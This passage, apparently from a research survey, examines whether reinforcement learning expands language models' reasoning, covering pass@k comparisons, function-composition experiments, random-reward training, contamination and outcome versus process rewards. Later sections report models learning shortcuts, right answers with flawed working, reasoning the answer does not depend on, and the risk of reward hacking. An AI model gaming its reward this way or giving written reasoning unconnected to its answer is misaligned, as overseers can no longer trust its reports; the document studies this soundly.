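With these changes, the starting model had some success on all 15 of the puzzle types for which the paper gives full results. These are eight of them:

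| Puzzle | First attempt: start | First attempt: ProRL | Most attempts tested | Solved by then: start | Solved by then: ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Rows of digits (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
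| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

In graph coloring, the solver has to color the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same color. On puzzles with 20 points, the starting model solved none on the first attempt, about 25% within 128 attempts, and 90% within 4,096. Stopping at 128 attempts would have made it look as if ProRL had gained a largely new ability.

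At the largest number of attempts tested, ProRL still had higher coverage than the starting model on the first three puzzles, where the starting model had been very weak. But ProRL didn't have this advantage on every puzzle where the starting model was weak. As the number of attempts increased, the starting model's coverage rose from zero to 100% on the dice puzzles, and from 4% to above ProRL's on leg counting.

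In leg counting, too, training split the questions into those ProRL answered correctly almost every time and those it never answered correctly. It solved 28% on the first attempt, 30% within two attempts and still only 30% within 1,024. Wang and colleagues explain falling coverage by this kind of split.

A model can lose one way of solving a problem without losing coverage. If it stops using path B but path A still solves the problem, it solves that problem more often than before. Wu and colleagues prove that under the ideal reweighting formula, pass@k can't fall for any number of attempts. Coverage falls only if the success rate on some problem drops, which can happen in a real network because all problems share the same weights.

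On standard tests of mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge, losses outnumbered gains. The second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388 of 3,404 questions. ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce some gains and losses, but usually in similar numbers.

The mathematics tests allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem. Uniform guessing would almost certainly solve every AIME problem in that many attempts, so the losses there mean little. The programming results are more convincing. On the larger of two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, the first version of ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21 relative to its base model over 2,048 attempts. This later test supports the original finding on code.

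However, the tally of 3,404 questions excludes the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where ProRL's coverage grew most clearly. It fairly summarizes ordinary school and programming tests but gives little information about unfamiliar tasks.

### A starting model that had already learned from R1

ProRL can't show that reinforcement learning creates reasoning in a model that has only been pretrained, because its starting model had already learned to imitate text written by R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. When the starting model solves a graph puzzle once in a few thousand attempts, part of that ability may come from R1's search during training, passed on through that text.

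ProRL therefore tests only whether a second round of search can add to what a small model learned by imitation, and the gains on some puzzles suggest that it can. The claim that "the base model could already do it" is also ambiguous here, because a skill the starting model had before ProRL might come from its own pretraining, R1's pretraining or R1's reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues suggest that starting reinforcement learning from a distilled model may help for a time, because distillation gives the search better attempts to work with. But starting from a distilled model doesn't by itself prevent a loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues took the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and trained it on mathematics for 300 updates with a different method. The model's pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Early in training, it had gained 13 problems and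 lost 22, and by the end it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### When coverage grows

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue's group mostly used tasks that pretraining covers well, where a base model can solve nearly every problem within a few hundred attempts. A model that starts with a pass@256 of 96% on MATH-500 can gain at most 4 points but could lose many more. ProRL's clearest gains came on artificial puzzles that the starting model almost never solved.

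*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests this explanation on artificial reasoning tasks with controlled pretraining data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability, neither easy nor hopeless. The second condition resembles the common practice of keeping only problems that the starting model sometimes solves.

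*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more extreme result. On one family of artificial programming puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model fully solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. If each of the 100 test puzzles got 128 attempts, the model's average success rate before reinforcement learning was below about 1 in 4,000, with 95% confidence. Plain trial and error would therefore have produced very few successes to learn from.

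The outcome also seems to depend on the model and its earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly pretrained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the same model was first fine-tuned on written solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This may help explain why different teams see different effects, but it only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because their curves often cross after more than 32 attempts and their mathematics models had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

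The closest thing to a replication is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which applied plain RLVR to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 over three mathematics tests fell by 0.5 points, but results differed widely between models. Qwen3-8B improved on all three tests, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse on all three, falling from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500. Of the 15 combinations of model and test, seven went up, six went down and two stayed the same.

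They then added help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 32 or 256 attempts, and fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, on problems they had selected by difficulty. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the starting models'. Of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the new models solved 226, though they also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

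The result suggests that a little imitation can help the search find successes it would otherwise miss. But some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved only 15% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured 85% for a related model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt, the length limit or the way the program read answers may have lowered the starting models' scores. If so, some of the improvement would come from recovering skills the models already had.

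If missing skills are the obstacle, developers can also teach them before reinforcement learning begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends choosing text for late pretraining by whether it teaches the basic skills reinforcement learning will need, as well as whether it immediately raises accuracy. The review cites a model that stopped improving under reinforcement learning, then started improving again after further pretraining on examples of particular reasoning habits.

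### What pass@k can't show for any number of attempts

More attempts make pass@k a more sensitive test, but no number of failures proves that an ability is absent (see the first section). Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

The results also depend on the sampling settings. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. Suppose that a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If the program applies the temperature first, as is usual, the second token's probability drops to 2.5%, and the cutoff then removes it. A solution that begins with that token will never appear, however many attempts the model gets,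 although without these settings the model would produce that token one time in ten. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but Yue's group found that above 1.0 the base model's text became less coherent and its scores dropped.

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, not the methods it uses. In the multiplication example from the first section, a model could find 17 × 24 by splitting up 24 or by working out 17 × 25 and subtracting 17. If a model already knew the first method and training taught it the second, its score on that problem wouldn't change. Two models with equal coverage may therefore reason differently, and a model that loses coverage may still have learned a new method for other problems.

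Pass@k also gives the same credit for one success in 1,000 attempts as for 1,000. The difference matters to anyone without a verifier, who could not pick out the one correct attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. Uniform guessing gets an AIME answer right 0.1% of the time, so a τ of 1% would exclude nearly all such luck. It would also exclude rare but genuine solutions, and researchers have to choose τ, just as they choose k. With a τ of 1%, ProRL's skill at the 20-point graph puzzles would look almost entirely new, although pass@k over 4,096 attempts suggests that the base model already had most of it.

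## Teaching a model to combine functions it already knows

When a trained model solves problems that its base model almost never solved, researchers usually can't tell how much of the skill is new, because they don't know what the base model learned from its pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing a task and teaching the model its elements themselves. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

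### Functions with meaningless names

The researchers wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, for example by removing the vowels, reversing the order or doubling every letter. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as `func_2`. The model had no doubt learned in pretraining what removing vowels means, but it could not have learned from the web that `func_2` does this. A model that hasn't learned what the names mean can solve the problems only by luck.

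The first stage taught the model what each function name meant. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a single function and asked it to work out the function's output for a given string, with ten attempts at each of 50,000 problems. They kept the correct attempts, deleted the definitions from the questions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. They never showed the model the definitions again.

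In the second stage, the model practiced on nested functions through reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward if its final string was right. The model saw no worked solutions to nested problems. The researchers also split the functions into two sets, one for practice and one for testing, so the model could not do well by memorizing particular combinations.

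One problem in the paper is `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The solver has to work from the inside out:

1. `func_2` removes the vowels, so "htoek" becomes "htk".
2. `func_14` doubles every letter, which gives "hhttkk".
3. `func_10` makes the letters alternately lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK".

The order matters, because swapping the last two steps would give "hhTTkk". A model that had practiced only single functions left out the doubling and answered "hTk". A model that had practiced pairs got "hHtTkK", although it had never practiced three functions at once. In its working, it first doubled every letter of the original string, including the vowels, then went back and used "htk".

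### Practice on pairs carries over to deeper nesting

Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of the model from the same starting point. One practiced single functions by reinforcement learning, and another practiced pairs. A third had the same pairs but learned by supervised fine-tuning on its own correct attempts, over several rounds. These are their accuracies on functions they had not practiced in the second stage:

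| Functions in the problem | Reinforcement learning on single functions | Reinforcement learning on pairs | Fine-tuning on correct attempts at pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | near 0 | 27% | at most 2.6% |
| 4 | near 0 | about 15% | near 0 |

The version trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If errors came only from the individual steps, it should have solved about 0.9², or 81%, of the pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, so it must have lacked something besides accuracy on each function. Training on pairs supplied much of what was missing, but it helped less as more functions were combined, and accuracy fell to a few percent with five functions.

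The errors support this reading. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. More than half of the answers from the starting model and the two unsuccessful versions ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. None of the answers from the version trained on pairs ignored it. The most common mistake in that version, found in 55% of its answers, was to get an individual function wrong while following the right plan.

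The first stage used 116,000 examples with exactly one function each, which may have taught the model to handle one function and stop. Llama's pretraining text surely included a lot of nested code, so practice on pairs may have produced some of the improvement by restoring a habit that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested problems with the function definitions shown would help settle this.

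The failure of fine-tuning on pairs is surprising, because both methods learn from the model's own correct attempts. But reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, and it samples new attempts after every update. These differences may matter because a flawed attempt can still reach the right answer. For example, one function removes repeated letters, which leaves "abc" unchanged, so an attempt that ignores the function can still be correct. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy that attempt along with the sound ones, whereas reinforcement learning would penalize the same shortcut on strings where it fails. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and the fine-tuning also used a learning rate 20 times higher.

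Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over as many as 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model gradually caught up, as base models had in Yue and colleagues' tests. On problems with more functions, the gap widened as attempts increased. On five-function problems, a version trained on both single functions and pairs led by 4 points on the first attempt and by about 25 points after 1,024. Yuan's group calls this clear evidence of a new skill. They suspect that earlier studies missed such gains by testing on problems the base models could already solve.

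A gap that widens as attempts increase is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 0.4%. The trained model leads by only 0.4 points on one attempt, but over 1,024 attempts its chance of at least one success is 98%, compared with 10% for the starting model. The gap will widen at first whenever both success rates are very low. This widening shows that the starting model seldom solved these problems, and the gap would close again with enough further attempts.

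### Transfer to an arithmetic puzzle

The more striking result concerns a different task. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 95, 14 and 18 make 99, because 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The researchers fine-tuned some models on basic Countdown skills as well as the string functions, then gave them reinforcement learning on strings only. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was as follows:

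| Basic Countdown skills taught first? | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | fails completely |

Practice in nesting string functions doubled accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, but only for a model that already had the puzzle's basic skills. On four-number puzzles, the model with both the basic skills and the string practice reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. The failure in the last row may be partly due to the answer format and not just missing arithmetic, because the two tasks require different formats and fine-tuning teaches the format too. The ability to combine numbers also did not come wholly from strings, since the model already solved 17% of the puzzles. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Yuan and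 colleagues accordingly claim only that the model had no *reinforcement learning* on combined problems in the second task.

### How sharper parts make a new whole

Wang and colleagues explain new abilities without any separate skill of combining. On their account, described in the first section, gains on each step multiply along a chain, so longer chains benefit more. Take an illustrative problem with 20 independent steps:

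- If each step succeeds with probability 0.6, the whole succeeds with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000.
- If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12% of the time.

Each step is only one and a half times as reliable as before, but the model is more than 3,000 times as likely to complete the whole sequence. It now needs about eight attempts per solution, down from about 27,000. In 1,024 attempts, the first model would probably have found no solution, even though it already got each step right more than half the time.

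In one of the artificial systems Wang and colleagues used to test this, the letters *k* and *p* stand for knitting stitches and the capitals *K* and *P* undo them, so *kp* followed by *PK* leaves nothing. After 100 updates of practice at combining just two such elements, the models could solve 22.6% of the longer chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues count a chain as solvable if the success rate is at least one in eight. Among the chains that became solvable, the average success rate was about 60%. The other 77% of chains remained below the threshold.

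Training on single steps was enough for many of Wang's chains but almost useless for Yuan's nested functions. One plausible reason is that Wang's chains repeat the same kind of operation on the result so far, like adding up a column of numbers, which a pretrained model already knows how to do. Yuan's model had to work out the order of several different functions, and it had just been fine-tuned on examples that never required this. If this is right, improving single steps is enough only when a model already knows how to combine them.

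Several other experiments suggest that models often don't learn to combine skills by practicing them separately. *OMEGA* (2025) tested pairs of mathematical skills. After reinforcement learning on each skill separately, models often scored above 69% on both, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed the two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills didn't reliably help with the combined tasks.

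Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used Yuan's string functions to test what the practice material must include. They distinguish skills, such as removing vowels, from routing, which means choosing where each intermediate result goes next. When they left a function out of reinforcement learning, the model became worse at using it in new combinations. More practice on that function by itself didn't fix this, but practice on combinations that included it did. The best results came when fine-tuning covered every skill in worked combinations and reinforcement learning then concentrated on new combinations.

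In that arrangement, fine-tuning already shows the model how to combine skills. Yuan's model succeeded without such examples, but *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a directly conflicting result. Its models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each answer in the next problem. Models that had seen two-problem examples during fine-tuning learned to handle three to five problems, while those that had the individual skills but no combined examples didn't improve at all.

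The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the conflict. Yuan's model practiced on pairs of functions, which it sometimes got right even at the start. The models in *Select and Improve* practiced on chains of three to five parts. A model that had never combined anything would probably complete almost none of these, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

### The edge of competence

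Testing how much the difficulty matters requires controlling pretraining as well. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of schools in several towns are related, and the model has to work out one of those numbers. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

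The team then ran reinforcement learning separately on four ranges of difficulty. In their tests, an attempt counted as correct only if the answer and every step were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the results.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but never raised pass@128, which was already close to its maximum in the pretrained model. On harder problems, where there was room for improvement, the results depended on the training problems. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were either already familiar or far too hard.

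We would expect this from the training rule, since a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. As practice makes each step more reliable, some attempts at longer problems start to succeed, so the model can learn from those problems too. Zhang's team recommends checking regularly which problems the model fails on its first attempt but solves within many attempts.

They also tested what happens when the basic skills are missing. They pretrained models on problems in one setting, up to 20 operations long, and added a few two-operation problems in a second setting with different vocabulary. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models didn't learn to solve its problems. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. These models had already seen long problems in the first setting, so they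 needed to transfer a way of combining steps rather than invent one.

Zhang's experiment and Yuan's Countdown result both suggest that the ability to combine skills can transfer to a new task once the model has that task's basic skills. In Zhang's experiment this ability came from pretraining, while Yuan's group attributes it to reinforcement learning.

### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues count combining known functions as a new skill because people learn in the same way. They cite the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire new skills by combining old ones and then making the combination automatic. A child who can estimate, multiply and subtract, for example, still has to learn to combine them to do long division. If such combinations didn't count, hardly anyone would learn a new skill after early childhood. The model in the string experiment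 also learned something more general than particular combinations, because it could nest functions it had never practiced nesting and it improved at Countdown. It had not acquired this skill by practicing the separate functions to 90%. *Primitives and Paths* likewise concludes that shifting probability between existing solutions can't explain every gain.

A sceptic can accept all these results and point out how much the model could already do. Supervised fine-tuning had taught it the functions, and pretraining had made nested code familiar. The model also had to solve some pairs by itself before it could earn a reward, so reinforcement learning made it do more often what it already did occasionally. Success on three or four functions could then come from doing the same thing more reliably, with no further discovery. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026)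 is similarly cautious. It accepts that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could also teach the basic functions, and think that random exploration would be an inefficient way to find them.

The sceptic is probably right about the ingredients, but the result isn't trivial. Before the second stage, the model mostly ignored nesting. Afterwards it followed a procedure that worked on unfamiliar functions, which more practice on the ingredients had not produced. Whether to call this a new ability or a rare habit made reliable depends mainly on how rare the habit was before. It wasn't very rare on pairs, but it was so rare on deeper problems that the model effectively couldn't solve them.

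### From toy functions to mathematics

Yuan and colleagues list the artificial task as a limitation because the skills in real reasoning are less clearly separated. A nested expression also specifies which functions to use and in what order, whereas choosing the right steps often takes most of the effort in a mathematical proof.

Countdown is a little closer to real problems because the solver has to choose the operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on it and recorded the structure of each solution. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on, using arrangements of operations they had not practiced either, so they had learned more than how to extend a familiar pattern. But they remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), even compared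 with other expressions of the same depth. A general skill of combining operations would presumably depend less on the shape of the expression.

The best evidence from ordinary mathematics comes from *Composition-RL* (2026), which joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of three-problem chains after reinforcement learning on joined pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters improved by 10 to 27 points, and scores on standard mathematics tests rose too. So the string result seems to extend to mathematics, as long as someone has already set the order of the parts.

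It extends less well to problems where the solver has to find a new approach. In *OMEGA*, reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a qualitatively different strategy. Those experiments date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The experiments also trained models on separate skills, which Yuan's group thinks is why the models didn't learn to combine them. Practice on combinations might help models combine skills, but it isn't clear what practice would teach a model to find a strategy it never tries.

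## What changes when the reward changes

Most of the experiments so far rewarded attempts that ended in the right answer. But one popular family of models also improved a great deal when rewards were assigned at random. This is surprising if reward directs the search, because changing the reward should then change which solution paths remain after training, and a meaningless reward should teach the model nothing.

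### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of mathematics problems, using a different reward in each run. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. For each reward, the table shows the model's gain after 300 updates and the share of its answers containing Python code after 150 updates.

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain in points | Answers with code |
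|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 65% |
| Correct answer | The right final answer | 29.1 | 47% |
| Majority answer | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 72% |
| Wrong answer | The most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 82% |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 93% |

Rewards given by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They still produced a gain when the researchers changed the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1%.

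Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward tracked the right answer. The gains also varied by test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

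### How a coin toss can push in one direction

Random rewards penalize as many correct answers as they reward. GRPO's advantages average zero, so the random pushes up and down should cancel. Rewarding some correct answers by chance therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Clipping upsets this balance. It stops rewards from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by 20%, and also stops penalties from lowering it further once it has fallen by 20%. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability happens to go above 0.6, only penalties still affect it and they bring it back down, while below 0.4 only rewards do and they bring it back up.

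A token with a starting probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Its lower limit of 0.68 still works, so the limits can push the token's probability back up when it falls but can't hold it down when it rises. The same is true of any token that starts above 5/6. On average, random rewards therefore raise the probability of what the model was already likely to write.

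Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways. Without it, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains over 650 updates, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

Training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python more often. The model often writes a short program and then predicts its output without running it. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." produced much of the gain without any training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit tends to produce correct answers.

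Rewarding correct answers led to a different mix of solution methods. The model used code more often early in training, then less as it got better at working in ordinary language. In another test, when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for correct answers still helped.

### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind *The Invisible Leash?*) propose memorization as another explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question word for word for 54.6% of them, and it gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model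 completed none of the questions.

On this account, MATH-500 questions and their solutions were in Qwen's pretraining text, and random rewards helped the model recall them. As in the earlier tests with DeepSeek's instruction, part of the gain also came from undoing the effect of the prompt, in this case the official chat format, which had lowered the base model's starting score.

The team then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems and less on the ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

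These results are good evidence of contamination, but they don't show that memory explains the whole effect. In the arithmetic experiment, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers because the long decimals made exact matches very rare. It therefore contained much more information than a right-or-wrong reward. The model also gave its tokens lower probabilities on the ten-step problems, typically about 0.5. If the clipping argument is right, that alone would remove most of the effect of random rewards, whether or not the model had seen the problems. And Shao's team found that the model stayed accurate on familiar benchmark questions when the numbers changed, which it could not have done by repeating memorized answers.

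In both explanations, clipping strengthens what the model is already likely to produce. They differ on whether that is a habit or a remembered solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a third view, that strong models gain from random rewards regardless of model family and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy.

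The prompt can affect the result of training even when it contains no real problem and the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. Presumably the instruction led the model to write some mathematical working, which random updates could then strengthen.

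A higher score after training doesn't show that the reward selected anything, because the starting model and the algorithm can also influence what the model learns. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* says that large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvement, and its conference summary recommends random-reward runs as a control. These findings do less to weaken the claim that reward directs the search, because the correct reward had effects that the random reward lacked. It improved other model families, worked on new arithmetic and moved Qwen away from code.

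### Right answers with wrong working

Even an accurate verifier can miss mistakes in the reasoning if it checks only the final answer. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24. One correctly computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds them to get 408. Another writes 17 × 20 = 330 and 17 × 4 = 78, and also gets 408. The other two get the wrong answer. With an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, GRPO gives both correct answers an advantage of +1 and both wrong answers −1. It therefore reinforces the false statement "17 × 4 = 78" as strongly as the true statement "17 × 4 = 68".

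With a process reward that gives a point only when every step is right, the sound attempt gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Outcome rewards can still remove an error that causes wrong answers to other problems, but they are much worse at removing errors that rarely affect an answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured the difference in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school math problems in GSM8K. Their reinforcement learning was a form of expert iteration, so it didn't directly penalize failures. For each trained model, people checked the working in 200 solutions with correct answers.

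| Training | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning using the outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
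| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning using the step model | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same share of wrong answers, but after training on answers alone, almost a fifth of the correct answers had flawed working. These estimates are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters flagged it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

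The outcome model is a network that predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. It was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the answer labels. This is probably because a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the model learns to predict a wrong answer after a bad step. A verifier that checks only the final answer makes no such prediction. The fifth row also shows that outcome rewards don't necessarily produce bad steps, at least if the model writing the solutions starts by imitating good ones and a learned model selects the final attempt.

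### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Sound working can still be irrelevant to how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. Let p_k be the probability it gives its final answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

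(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the first token on, the score is near zero. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% for the second, the score is about 0.25, using natural logarithms.

They also measure sufficiency, or whether someone else could follow the reasoning. A second language model reads the reasoning with the answer deleted and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two predictions agree. This test is lenient because two wrong predictions can agree.

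The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, already tuned to follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. Outcome rewards raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1, so the model's answer on those tasks was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and on average 5 points better. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning did 18 points better. In the terms of the first section, training with the same reward seems to have stored results for some tasks and a useful written procedure for others.

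The model could often learn the missing procedure when given examples. On eight tasks with low scores, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also ended well above the roughly 30% reached without the examples. The model had apparently learned shortcuts from outcome rewards because it seldom wrote reasoning worth rewarding.

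### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Developers could also reward progress along the way, which is called reward shaping, but this risks reward hacking. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this risk.

Let s be the current state, which for a language model is the text so far, and s′ the state after the next step. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how promising it is. For each step, add

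F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem says that a policy is best with these additions exactly when it is best without them. It also has a converse. If an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

The proof of the first part is mostly cancellation. Over a path of T steps, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

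total added reward = γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If Φ is zero at the end of every attempt, the total is −Φ(starting state), which is the same for all attempts at a problem because they share a starting state.

Take 17 × 24 again, with γ = 1 and these made-up values of Φ:

| Path | Start | After 17 × 20 = 340 | After the second multiplication | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
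| Writes 17 × 4 = 58 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The correct path receives bonuses of +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, and the incorrect one receives +0.3, −0.4 and −0.1. Both sets add up to −0.2. With the verifier's reward included, the totals are 0.8 and −0.2, so the correct path still leads by 1. The only difference is that the wrong multiplication now receives −0.4 immediately, which helps an algorithm that scores steps separately.

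This does not help plain GRPO, which scores whole attempts and subtracts the group's mean, so a constant added to every attempt's score cancels out. An extra reward can affect plain GRPO only if it changes some attempts' scores more than others, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the goal stays the same.

### Step bonuses and length penalties

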